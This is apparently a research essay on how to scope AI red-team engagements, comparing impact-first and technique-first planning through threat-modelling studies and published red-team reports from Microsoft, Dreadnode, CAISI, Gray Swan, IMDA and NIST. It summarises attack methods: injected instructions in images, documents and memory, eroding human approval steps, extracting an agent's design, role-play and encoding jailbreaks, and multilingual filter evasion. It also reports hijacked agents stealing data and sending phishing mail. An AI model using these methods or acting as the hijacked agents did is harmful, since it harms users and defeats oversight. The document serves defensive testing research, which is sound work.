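The catalogue doesn't show which of its entries deserves the most time. NVIDIA points out that the impact of a direct injection usually stays within the attacker's own session, while poisoned shared documents can affect other users. That is a good reason to spend longer on indirect injection. But an employee who gets this chatbot to show a confidential file has caused harm even if no other session is affected.

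Both plans omit the obvious danger that the chatbot may give a false answer when nobody has attacked it. The team set a high requirement for preventing misinformation because staff use the answers in security work, where a false one could lead to a security incident at a customer. But its scenarios cover only false answers that result from bad data or improper input. In its final report, the team acknowledges that it didn't check whether the answers were true, and it advises users to watch for invented information. None of the twelve ATLAS entries would have filled this gap, but OWASP's list might have, since it includes misinformation.

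### Ten working days, spent two ways

Suppose each plan gets ten working days. The impact-first team spends three days on scenarios and six on testing. It needs a day and a half to follow one scenario through the input checks, the model and the output checks, so it tests the four scenarios rated high overall. The technique-first team chooses its entries in one day and tests them for six, at half a day each. It then needs two days to work out what harm its successes could do. Each team spends its last day on the report.

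All the durations are invented. The counts follow from them and from the matched table.

| | Impact-first | Technique-first |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 3 days | 1 day |
| Testing | 6 days, four scenarios | 6 days, twelve entries |
| Working out harm after testing | None, done during planning | 2 days |
| Report | 1 day | 1 day |
| High-risk scenarios reached | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All adopted scenarios reached | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
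| ATLAS entries tried | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The impact-first team tries three entries for R-1, three for R-2 and one for R-3, and reuses one of the R-1 entries for R-6. The technique-first team touches every high-risk scenario except R-6, but half a day may be only long enough to see whether a method works on the model. For example, the team might get a false document into the store without finding out whether the chatbot repeats the false claim to other users.

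These results depend on the invented durations. If each scenario took two days, the impact-first team would reach only three high-risk scenarios, the same number as the technique-first team. If automation halved the time for each technique, the technique-first team would finish its list in three days and could spend the remaining three days following two scenarios all the way through.

Counting working days also leaves out how many people are involved. The institute's example assigns 13 people to writing the risk scenarios, so the planning would take 39 person-days if all of them attended for three days. The technique-first team might need only one person to choose the entries, but working out the harm would take another 26 person-days if the same 13 people spent two days on it.

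Each team also does best on the count based on its own kind of list. A less biased way to compare the teams is by which of the three weaknesses from the real engagement each would have found. An impact-first team that ran only the original procedures for its four scenarios would have found the unfiltered confidential documents. It would have missed the other two, because the evidence for them came from R-4 and from procedures that the real team added later.

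The technique-first team would have had a good chance of finding those two weaknesses, since its list includes direct injection, jailbreaks and system prompt extraction. But half a day on each technique might not have been enough, since the real team's planned injections for R-1 failed. The technique-first team would have found the unfiltered documents only if the store already contained a misfiled one.

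The technique-first team might well have found more weaknesses, but it was likely to miss the one with the clearest link to harm. When the chatbot shows an employee a confidential file, the information has already reached someone who shouldn't have it. By contrast, the team thought harmful text was unlikely to cause damage in the current system, because staff review the chatbot's answers before customers see them and no other program executes its output.

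The impact-first team's choice of four scenarios also depended on scores that changed after testing. The real team had rated the feasibility of R-1 as high, but after testing it rated the feasibility of harm from prompt injection as low. It also lowered both impact and feasibility for wrong uploads from high to medium. The ten-day plan left out R-4 because of its lower rating, but R-4 had produced two of the seven successes.

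## Studies that compare ways of scoping

The comparison of the two ten-day plans depended largely on invented durations. A fair test would give similar teams the same system and the same hours, and vary only whether their plans start from an impact or a technique. The closest published study comes from the car industry and doesn't involve AI. Its participants looked for security threats in designs but didn't attack anything. The closest study of AI red teaming involved thousands of attacks, but it varied the wording of the instructions and kept the attack method the same.

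### Ranking risks first or last

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared two methods at two companies. At each company, two teams analysed the same system. One team used STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types, to work through a diagram of the system. It wrote down every threat it could find and ranked the threats at the end, an approach the paper calls risk-last.

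The other team used eSTRIDE, a risk-first variant that some of the researchers had devised. The team first listed the system's assets and decided how much it mattered to keep each one secret, unaltered and available. It then followed the important assets through the diagram and ignored threats that couldn't affect what mattered. For example, a team that needed to protect a software update from tampering, but didn't need to keep it secret, would skip threats that only reveal its contents.

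The first company makes trucks and has more than 100,000 employees. Its teams analysed a phone app that updates the software in a truck's control units, and most of the participants had security training. The second is a smaller firm that develops and tests self-driving technology. Its teams were security novices and analysed a simulator for testing components. Fifteen people took part, including two students who only observed. Each team spent one day on training and up to two on the analysis.

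| | Truck maker, risk-last | Truck maker, risk-first | Self-driving firm, risk-last | Self-driving firm, risk-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Medium-priority threats | 2 | 1 | 22 | 10 |
| Low-priority threats | 6 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| All correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong, or too vague to assess | 15 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Time taken | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |
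| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

Both methods produced correct threats at about the same rate, but the risk-first teams found at least twice as many high-priority ones. At the truck maker, part of that gap arose because the risk-last team finished more than an hour earlier. It found 1.0 high-priority threats per hour, and the risk-first team found 1.5. At the self-driving firm, where the risk-first team finished sooner, the risk-last team found 0.9 per hour and the risk-first team found 2.6.

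The risk-first teams also missed fewer high-priority threats. At the truck maker, the risk-first team found every one that either team reported. At the self-driving firm, the two teams together found 17. The risk-first team found 15 of them and the risk-last team found 6. The two that the risk-first team missed show that a team can overlook serious threats when it narrows its search.

The threats the risk-first team left out were mostly minor. At the truck maker, the risk-last team found two medium-priority and four low-priority threats that the risk-first team did not. The risk-first team had skipped three of these under its rules and dismissed the other three as infeasible.

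Ranking risks first didn't reveal serious threats sooner. The truck maker's risk-last team found three of its four high-priority threats on the first working day. The risk-first team spent most of that day on its diagram and found one high-priority threat.

### Vague threats and bad rankings

An earlier paper by Tuma and colleagues (2019), which covers only the truck maker, gives more detail about the 15 reports from the risk-last team that the researchers couldn't accept. One of them read: "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The risk-first team reported the same threat but worked out how somebody could collect the data. A finding as vague as the risk-last team's fails the test of whether the owner can act on it.

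In 2019 the researchers put these 15 reports in a separate category, which gave the risk-last team perfect precision (the share of assessed threats that were correct). In 2021 they counted the reports as errors, and precision fell to 12 out of 27, or 44%. Most of the 15 concerned low-priority threats, so the stricter rule has little effect on the comparison of serious ones. But at least one concerned a serious threat that the risk-first team had described properly.

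The risk-last teams also had to rank their threats at the end. The novices' rankings matched the researchers' only 32% of the time, and the researchers lowered half of the novices' rankings. The truck maker's team matched the researchers 73% of the time. A technique-first red team faces the same difficulty when it assigns severity after testing. Starting with risks doesn't avoid the difficulty, since the risk-first novices had to judge how important assets were before they began. The study has no comparable score for those judgements.

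### How far the car-industry result carries

Each company had only one pair of teams, so chance could easily explain the result. If the two methods were equally good and ties were impossible, the risk-first team would do better in both companies a quarter of the time.

The teams differed in other ways too. The truck maker's risk-first team had an extra member, a trainee, and the risk-last team's expert on the system arrived half an hour late on the final day. Tuma and colleagues consider team dynamics the most important complication, because some groups work better together.

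The lead researcher graded the threats and knew which method the group had invented. She discussed unclear cases with experts from the companies, which is a partial safeguard, but the grading could still favour eSTRIDE. The method assumes that serious threats lie near important assets, so a team using it may overlook a serious threat elsewhere, and a grader who shares the assumption may give that threat a low rating. The study didn't test the assumption, although the researchers saw nothing to contradict it.

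The comparison also differs from the choice a red team faces. Both kinds of team used the same six threat types, so the study tests when to consider consequences, not whether to start from a list of harms or a catalogue of techniques such as ATLAS. Nobody attacked the systems, so the risk-last teams had none of the evidence a technique-first red team gets from trying attacks. That evidence is the main reason to start with techniques. For example, Microsoft's testers discovered that a model would follow instructions in a picture that it refused in text.

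Even so, the result is the best evidence available that when people consider consequences early, they probably spend more of their time on threats that experts regard as serious and find fewer other threats.

### Other experiments with threat modelling

Attack trees begin with an attacker's goal, so they resemble impact-first planning. A misuse case describes how a hostile person would interact with the system. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024) summarises two comparisons of these methods, one with students and one with practitioners. The one with practitioners is *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (Karpati, Redda and colleagues, 2014). Attack trees did better in both, but in at least one the difference in the number of threats found wasn't statistically significant.

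These results are weak evidence about scoping, because a count of threats ignores how serious they are. At the self-driving firm, for example, the risk-last team found more threats than the other team (40 to 32) but fewer high-priority ones (6 to 15). Misuse cases don't start from a catalogue of techniques either.

Other researchers have kept the checklist and changed how people work through it. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated an experiment that compared applying STRIDE to each part of a system with applying it to each interaction between parts. The 2024 paper reports that the teams working by interaction did better, but the difference was again not statistically significant. Mbaka and Tuma think practitioners have little evidence for choosing among threat-analysis techniques, because earlier experiments were inconclusive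 on some measures.

*Hybrid Threat Modeling Method* (Mead, Shull and colleagues, 2020) describes a comparison of STRIDE with two quite different starting points, using an aircraft maintenance system and a swarm of drones. "Persona non grata" starts from an invented attacker with particular motives and skills. Security Cards prompt people to brainstorm about several aspects of a threat.

The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has summarised the mistakes that go with each method:

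| Method | False alarms | Missed threats |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Moderately few | Moderately many |
| Persona non grata | Few | Finds only some types of threat, but consistently |
| Security Cards | Many | Finds almost all types |

The STRIDE ratings come from a different study than the other two, so the table supports only a rough comparison. It suggests that inventing an attacker narrows the search much as a short list of feared harms does. False alarms should matter less to a red team than to people working on paper, because a red team can try a doubtful attack and drop it if it fails, but it can't test a type of threat that nobody considered. This is a reason to start broadly when trials take little time or money.

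Bow-tie analysis is closer to impact-first planning. Its diagram puts an unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. In *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security*, graduate students with no security modelling experience did about as well as security experts, provided the scope was well defined and the system familiar. This is encouraging for companies that want their own staff to help plan an engagement. But the researchers took their comparison with misuse cases from a separate experiment, and no group started from techniques.

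### Changing how the instructions name a harm

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 AI red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and 190 automated. The instructions differed in thirteen respects, including length, the use of examples and whether they defined harm. Some testers were told little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others were given a whole classification of harms.

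The researchers took five real sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute had written for human testers. They had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. For physical harm, the broad version named only "physical harm", the medium version named loss of life, and the detailed version added instructions for making one particular poison.

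An attacking model then wrote 100 prompts from each version and used them against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. It revised its prompts by the same procedure every time. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. Removing faulty responses left 20,812 results.

| Harm named | Broad | Medium detail | High detail |
|---|---|---|---|
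| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Overall, attacks succeeded most often when the instructions named the harm broadly and least often when they gave a medium level of detail. Success rose again at high detail entirely because of psychological harm. For the other two types of harm, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more detailed.

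More detailed instructions can be less effective against a model with strong safeguards. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with about 5% for each of the two more detailed versions. Feffer and colleagues think that explicitly mentioning a severe harm triggers refusals that a vaguer request can avoid.

If an impact-first planner copies a feared disaster word for word into an automated tool's instructions, the target may refuse nearly everything, and its owner may wrongly conclude that the disaster can't happen. The planner can keep the disaster in the plan but give the tool several wordings of it, some of them broad.

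The higher rate for broad instructions doesn't make them better, because an attacker told to cause "physical harm" can settle for whatever the model will most readily discuss. One success with the poison could matter more than many minor successes, such as careless advice about ladders. Each kind of harm also had only one detailed version, so the effect of detail is hard to separate from the effect of the example chosen. A different poison or way of causing death might have given a different result.

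### Examples, definitions and length

Instructions that contained worked examples had a success rate of 21.7%, against 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm succeeded less often than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%). These results might seem to support technique-first planning, since an example can show the attacker what to do, whereas a definition describes the harm.

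The evidence is too weak for that. The researchers chose the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions. Either all versions of a set had examples or none did, and the same was true of definitions. With only five originals, another difference between them, such as tone or layout, could explain the gap. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that the sets with definitions may have been less effective for other reasons. Some of the examples also illustrated harms or topics rather than methods of attack.

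Instruction length had the strongest statistical association with success. Short instructions succeeded 18.0% of the time, medium ones 14.9% and long ones 19.2%. But after the researchers adjusted for the target, the type of harm and the other factors, short instructions did better than long ones. The researchers again measured length in the finished texts rather than assigning it.

Two teams with the same list of harms and the same tool may get different results because one wrote longer instructions. Teams should therefore publish, or at least describe, their instructions along with their results.

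### Comparing the harm with the model

Feffer and colleagues also asked whether the choice of harm matters as much as the choice of target model. Their answer uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An attack that succeeds 17% of the time has odds of 0.17 ÷ 0.83, or about 0.205.

The statistical model gives each target and each kind of harm its own adjustment to the logarithm of the odds. The standard deviation of these adjustments was 0.273 for targets and 0.214 for harms. A typical change of target therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.31 (e^0.273), and a typical change in the kind of harm multiplies them by about 1.24 (e^0.214).

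Starting from a 17% success rate, multiplying the odds of success by 1.24 raises the rate to about 20.3%, and multiplying them by 1.31 raises it to about 21.2%. The choice of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the choice of target, but neither had a very large effect. Together, the target, the type of harm and all the features of the instructions explained only about 10% of the variation in results.

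These estimates are rough because they measure spread across only three kinds of harm and five models. The 1.24 also refers to the kind of harm named, not to how precisely the instructions described it. The evidence for an effect of length or detail is probably weaker than the paper's very small p-values suggest. The calculation includes 20,812 attacks, but these came from only 45 texts, and attacks from the same text are likely to resemble each other.

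The main patterns recurred when the researchers used a frontier model as the attacker, which raised success rates, and when they used it as the target, which lowered them. The recurrence makes it less likely that the patterns are specific to one small attacking model.

The experiment's main limitation for choosing between impacts and techniques is that no group of attacks started from a catalogue of techniques. Every version of the instructions named a harm, and the attack procedure never changed. The targets were bare models with no client records to leak and no tools to misuse. The researchers counted successes without weighing their consequences, so the success rates do not measure risk. The experiment does establish that an engagement's results depend partly on how its planners describe what they want, which applies to both ways of scoping.

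### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would compare starting points, as the car-industry study did, but use real attacks on AI products. The design below is a proposal with illustrative numbers.

1. Thirty companies each lend a working copy of an AI product, with its usual filters and permissions and with dummy data in place of real records.
2. For each product, the organisers form two teams of three people with similar experience. A coin toss decides which team starts from feared impacts and which starts from a fixed release of ATLAS.
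3. Both teams get ten days, the same tools and the same information about the product. They hand in their plans before testing, so that an outsider can check that each team followed its method.
4. The organisers combine the two teams' findings and remove anything that shows which team wrote them. Independent assessors then apply the five tests of deployment risk and estimate the expected loss from each finding.
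5. The owners fix what they can, and another team checks how much of the expected loss remains.

The main measure would be the share of the product's known expected loss that each team found. Suppose one product's known failures have a total expected loss of $500,000. The technique-first team finds eight failures that account for $100,000 of it, and the impact-first team finds three that account for $350,000. The impact-first team has found fewer failures but 70% of the expected loss, compared with 20% for the technique-first team.

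If the known failures include only those the two teams find, any failure that both miss will be left out of the calculation. The organisers should therefore add failures from a much longer independent test and from real incidents with similar products. These must include accidents, such as an administrator uploading the wrong file. Planting invented faults could easily bias the comparison, because ingenious injections would favour the technique-first team and business mistakes would favour the impact-first team.

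A trial with fewer than thirty products could miss a real difference between the methods. If one method did better on three out of four products in the long run, a trial with thirty would have about an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% threshold. With six products, that method would have to do better on all six to reach the threshold. The thirty-product trial would take 60 engagements and 1,800 person-days, not counting the assessors and the longer tests.

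The organisers should also record what each team has found after two days and after five. The truck maker's risk-last team was ahead after one day and behind at the end, so the best starting point may depend on how much time is available. A technique-first team with good automation might lead early because it can start testing almost at once. A company with only two days for testing couldn't see that early lead in a ten-day average.

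Adding a third team on each product, free to plan however it liked, would be worth the extra 900 person-days. Microsoft's advice to start from impacts comes from very experienced testers. If an equally experienced team that chose its own plan did as well as the other two, the starting point would matter less than the people on the team, and a company would do better to spend its money on hiring.

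AI agents could make a first version of the trial much cheaper. The organisers would give one agent the impact-first instructions and an identical agent the technique-first instructions, then run each hundreds of times on fresh copies of the same product. The two groups of runs would not differ in skill or teamwork, because both agents would use the same model and neither would remember earlier runs. The organisers would need many versions of each set of instructions to avoid mistaking an effect of the wording for an effect of the starting point.

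Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace studies of human participants. That applies here too, because an agent may follow a planning method literally where a person would soon abandon it. The agent trial could still show which products and budgets produce the largest differences, so the human trial could focus on those. For engagements that agents will carry out, the agent trial would be more relevant than the human one.

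## What published red-team reports found, and from which starting point

Nobody has run that trial, so the nearest substitute is red teams' published reports on their own engagements. Few of these reports explain whether the plan started from an impact or a technique, but a reader can often infer it from what the team set out to look for, and then ask whether a plan with the other starting point would have reached the same finding.

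### Microsoft's five case studies

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018 to look for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that fool older kinds of machine learning. Bullwinkel and colleagues cover the team's more than 80 operations since 2021. The team focused on application security at first and has increasingly tested for harmful content. It identifies risks and leaves the fixes to each product's engineers.

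The paper describes five operations in detail and labels each with entries from MITRE's catalogues. The starting points in the table below are inferred from those descriptions, and the last column is a judgement.

| Case | Where the team seems to have started | Catalogue labels | Would an ATLAS-led plan have reached it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests placed on an image | A harm: help with illegal activities | Model access, prompt injection | Yes |
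| Automated telephone scams | A new ability, persuasion, and a way to misuse it | Model access, jailbreak | The jailbreak, but probably not the scam |
| Users in distress | A kind of user and the harm to them | Model access, role-play | No |
| Gender stereotypes in pictures | A harm | Model access | No |
| Outdated video component | A weakness: old software | Three ATT&CK techniques | Probably not, unless the plan also used ATT&CK |

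Either kind of plan could have found the weakness in the image case. The team had chosen a harm in advance, but almost any forbidden request would have exposed the weakness. A technique-first planner who had listed prompt injection would only have needed to remember that text can be entered through an image.

In the scam case, Microsoft's team asked what a malicious user could do with a persuasive model, so it connected the model to speech software. A technique-first team would probably have stopped after jailbreaking the model and recording that it would write a scammer's script. The paper presents Microsoft's system as a proof of concept and doesn't estimate how many people it would fool.

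In the case of the distressed user, the team filed its technique, role-play, under "Defense Evasion". That label describes the testers, who were pretending to be bereaved, rather than a real bereaved person, who isn't evading anything. The paper lists the situations they acted out but not how the chatbots answered. The team's draft guidelines for such tests include examples of acceptable and risky answers for each scenario, and a list of possible harms sorted by severity. Once the guidelines are finished, other teams could use them as a catalogue, much as they use ATLAS, to test for harms that were first found by starting from impacts.

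For the gender test, the team labelled 50 pictures for each prompt, but the paper shows four representative pictures and gives no counts, so a reader can't tell how strong the bias was.

The video case is the exception in a paper that recommends starting from impacts. The team set out to find traditional vulnerabilities, especially in outdated components, and began by scanning the services that the application used. Nothing in the description suggests that it started from a feared harm. It is also the only one of the five cases where the paper reports what the owner changed. The obvious remedy for an outdated component is to install the new version, whereas changing how a model depicts secretaries takes more than updating one file.

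Three of the five cases depended on someone thinking about a harm or a user before thinking about methods. This is weak evidence of how often impact-first planning is needed, because the five cases are at most about 6% of the operations, and the team chose them to show that its way of describing vulnerabilities could handle very different risks.

### A year of testing agents

In June 2026, Microsoft summarised twelve months of engagements against agents already in use. The summary ranks failures with terms such as "high frequency" and does not give the number of engagements, so the ranking is best read as the testers' impression of which failures recurred.

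The red-teamers most consistently exploited weaknesses in the step where a person approves the agent's action. Sometimes they wore people down with repeated requests, took advantage of an agent that didn't ask every time, or reached a harmful result through small steps, none of which seemed worth reviewing. In several engagements, an attack that began with outside content led to stolen data or access to other systems, and the user did nothing except start the agent.

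This weakens the case for requiring approval before the email assistant sends mail. The approval step is a choke point only if the application always triggers it and the user can see what they are agreeing to. Microsoft recommends fixed rules for when the agent must ask, stricter approval for actions that are hard to undo, and a description taken from the actual commands instead of the agent's account of them. Either kind of plan should reach this failure, because an impact-first planner who works back from stolen mail runs into the approval step, and a technique-first planner can start from Microsoft's list of agent failures, which had included ways around approval since April 2025.

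Instructions hidden in outside content remained the most reliable way to get into the systems. Testers often used them to plant something in an agent's memory, where one success could affect many later sessions. They also found that misleading material from early in a session was hard to detect, because a defender has to examine the whole session and most of the systems had no way to do that. A team that tries each technique once and then resets the system would miss both problems.

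### A minor leak that led to grave attacks

One of Microsoft's findings counts against pure impact-first planning. Many of the attack chains with the worst outcomes depended on first getting the agent to reveal its design, such as what tools it had, which testers could often do just by asking.

Planners who rank harms tend to put system prompt leaks near the bottom. The team that tested the Japanese staff chatbot rated such a leak low for both impact and feasibility, which was reasonable for a chatbot that can't take any action. Someone who applied the same rating to an agent would skip a test that takes a few minutes and could lead to the most serious findings of the engagement.

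Scoring each harm separately can undervalue fixing a weakness that several attacks share. Suppose three attack chains against the email assistant have expected losses of $60,000, $90,000 and $30,000, and all three become easier once the attacker knows the names of the assistant's tools. Leaking those names does no damage alone, so the leak scores zero. But if fixing it would halve the expected loss from each chain, the fix would be worth $90,000, as much as eliminating the most expensive chain.

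A defender of impact-first planning can fairly reply that the planner stopped too soon. Working back from stolen mail should include asking what the thief would need to know, and the Idaho laboratory's method has a whole phase for that question. But the question sits several levels down an attack tree, where a planner with ten days is likely to cut it. The Idaho method also assumes that the attacker already understands the system, which would make it seem pointless to test whether the agent reveals its design. A technique-first planner avoids this difficulty because ATLAS lists system prompt extraction.

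Microsoft doesn't say how many chains "many" refers to, or how often an agent revealed its design without a successful attack following. If nearly every agent reveals its design when asked, the leak will precede trivial attacks as well as serious ones. Microsoft goes further and says the attacks relied on the leaked details, but it doesn't report trying the same attacks without them. Still, the test takes so little effort that the evidence doesn't need to be very strong to justify including it.

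### Llama Scout in three hours

Microsoft's engagements relied heavily on human judgement. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, a May 2026 paper from the security company Dreadnode, describes a far more automated test of Meta's Llama 4 Scout. An operator stated the aim in ordinary language, and Dreadnode's AI agent did the rest in about three hours.

The agent took 68 goals from a ready-made dataset of harmful and biased outputs. It combined three automated attack methods with five ways of presenting each request, one of which left it unchanged. The target was the bare model, and none of the goals came from a particular use of it. The plan was technique-first in this report's sense because methods were matched to a target before anyone asked who would be harmed, although it started from a list of forbidden outputs, which isn't quite a catalogue of techniques.

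The paper's headline is an attack success rate of 85%, from 674 attacks made up of 7,727 individual tries. Its own breakdown supports a lower figure:

| Outcome | Attacks | Severity of finding | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full jailbreak | 401 | Critical | 232 |
| Partial answer | 20 | High | 141 |
| Refusal | 253 | Medium | 48 |
| | | Low | 152 |
| **Total** | **674** | **Total** | **573** |

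The 85% is 573 findings divided by 674 attacks. But only 421 attacks (62%) got even a partial answer. The critical, high and medium findings also add up to 421, so the 152 low-severity findings are apparently refusals that the software counted as successes.

The rates for the three attack methods are 100%, 100% and 96%. These can't average 85% or 62%, so they must measure something else, perhaps the share of goals that a method achieved at least once. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and scored the answers, and the case study reports no human check of the scores.

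The comparisons between methods are still useful to a developer. Base64-encoded requests succeeded 75% of the time and plain ones 80%, while two role-play methods succeeded every time. If those differences hold up under a better judge, Meta would do well to address role-play before encodings. An impact-first engagement that pursued three or four disaster scenarios to the end would rarely produce enough attempts to reveal such differences.

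The findings include a phishing email, a ransomware program and a telephone script that sends voters to the wrong polling place. The paper's table of catalogue labels lists only two ATLAS entries for the whole study, direct prompt injection and jailbreak. The hundreds of findings are therefore examples of one broad weakness, that users can prompt this model to produce harmful content. The case study doesn't examine whether the ransomware would work on a real network or whether a criminal could easily get it elsewhere, and it records no response from Meta.

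Nobody timed a human team on the same 68 goals, so the paper's claim to have cut weeks of work to hours has no measured baseline. The paper also acknowledges that it has not compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's.

### Adding harms to an existing test

For its January 2025 agent-hijacking evaluation, the US government's CAISI started with an existing set of tests and then corrected it. The set was AgentDojo, an open-source project from ETH Zurich in which an agent works with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tools. In each test, the agent is doing a legitimate task when it reads data containing instructions for a malicious one. CAISI tested an agent built on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

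CAISI's staff noticed that AgentDojo left out three harms they considered priorities: running an attacker's program on the user's computer, stealing data in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. They spent several days fixing bugs and extending the tests, and then frequently got the agent to do all three. A team that ran AgentDojo unmodified could have reported full coverage without testing for any of these harms.

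Choosing better harms to test would not have been enough, because the agent looked fairly safe until red-teamers wrote tailored attacks that raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. They developed these attacks on one sample of office tasks and tested them on others, and the attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking settings. The impact-first step showed what a hijacked agent might do, and the work on techniques showed how easily somebody could hijack one. CAISI published its improved tests for others to use but doesn't say whether Anthropic changed anything.

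Those results are now almost two years old, and CAISI has since applied the same approach to other models. Its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek found that even the most secure one was, on average, 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI chose four things an attacker might want from an office agent and three routes in: email, calendar events and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks and kept the best one for each combination. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that searches for attacks tailored to each model, on one task and one route. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attacks than other open-weight models (which anyone can download) but fewer than the closed US models. A technique-first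 report based on the 31 known attacks would have contained no hijacking findings, and a careless reader could have concluded that hijacking was impossible.

Another result in the same assessment favours starting from consequences. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working exploits. A tester with only a list of jailbreaks would have thought the model well defended, even though it would have helped a tester who was worried about exploits and asked for one without sounding malicious. Refusing isn't always the right answer, because security staff also build exploits for good reasons. Anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own computers can also remove its safeguards.

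### Contests that fix the harm and leave the method open

In public contests, the organisers choose the harms and the participants choose the techniques. In a month-long contest in spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025) set 44 harmful behaviours for agents built on 22 models. Participants competing for $171,800 in prizes made 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes the successes as violations of the agents' deployment policies. The organisers did not have to predict which methods would work, because thousands of failed ideas cost them almost nothing.

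CAISI reports that in the later contest with 13 models, attacks developed against the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but seldom the other way round. A technique-first team with little time should therefore take its attacks from tests of the most resistant models. More capable models were not consistently more resistant, so a company can't assume that upgrading the model will protect its agent.

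Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority began a January 2026 exercise with a single feared impact, data leakage. It invited more than 80 testers from 14 countries, trained them in known styles of attack, and gave them three hours with seven simulated applications, each in English and in a regional language. A secret code hidden in each application stood in for the confidential data. The report by IMDA (2026) sorts the attempts by technique:

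| Technique | Success in English | Success in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Using gaps in how the model understands a language | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Using unusual characters or encodings | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Using politeness, authority or local customs | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Reframing the request as another task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

These rates are easier to compare than most because every success revealed the same kind of secret. A team that tested only in English would have ranked unusual characters as by far the weakest technique, but in the regional languages they worked more than half the time.

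The comparison between languages has some weaknesses. Testers faced the same seven challenges in both languages, so they could reuse what had already worked. The regional figures are averages across countries whose applications ran on two different models. The report gives an example of a request that failed in English and succeeded in Khmer, but the two versions were worded differently, which IMDA acknowledges may have contributed. The application developers can still act on the main result by testing their filters in every language they support.

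The 2024 edition had started from a harm, stereotyping, that can occur without an attacker. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, experts from nine countries tested four models for harmful stereotypes about social groups in their own countries and collected more than 1,000 successful prompts. They could not have found the stereotypes to test for in a catalogue of attacks.

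### When ordinary use scores worse than an attack

NIST's US pilot in autumn 2024, which compared red teaming with other kinds of testing, also began with harms, but deliberately trivial ones. Participants tried to make a television guide reveal spoilers, a meal planner ignore dietary needs, and a travel planner invent facts. The spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, and the other two tasks for risks such as bias and confident falsehoods. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) reports that any adult living in the United States could join and that 457 people enrolled.

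NIST scored each application from 0 to 10, with higher scores for greater risk:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Only the travel planner got its worst score under attack. The meal planner got its worst score on eight fixed prompts, most of them simple requests such as a barbecue recipe for someone with a nut allergy. An engagement that assumed a hostile user could have spent its whole budget on the meal planner without trying the requests it handled worst.

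The television guide's high score for ordinary use is less convincing. It averages trained annotators' ratings (3.58) with the users' own answers to a questionnaire (5.00). The annotators rated the red-team sessions slightly riskier than ordinary use, at 3.75, and the red-teamers answered a different questionnaire from the users.

A public agency can safely run an open exercise using stand-in harms, such as revealing how a series ends, but the exercise then loses most of its connection to deployment. Revealing an ending doesn't injure anyone, and a model may withhold a plot less reliably than it withholds a home address.

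Tests at a Thai bank produced a result much closer to its business. The technology arm of Kasikornbank put a chatbot that explains staff insurance and benefits through a Singaporean testing programme, expecting a routine check. Testers wrote to it in Thai, in Thai spelled with Roman letters, in English and in a mixture. When asked in Thai about the stock exchange, the chatbot named particular securities in a way that a reader could take as investment advice, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026). The same answer from a general chatbot might not count as a failure, but it is serious for a bank, which has to control who gives financial advice in its name. A team working from ATLAS might have produced that answer while testing jailbreaks and filed it as harmless.

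Companies with a product to protect seem to reach this view readily. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms. Participants chose risks to suit each application and rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. Many added red teaming to look for unusual cases. The foundation's first recommendation is to choose which risks to test based on context. Like Microsoft's advice, this recommendation is based on experience rather than a comparison of approaches.

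### What goes unpublished

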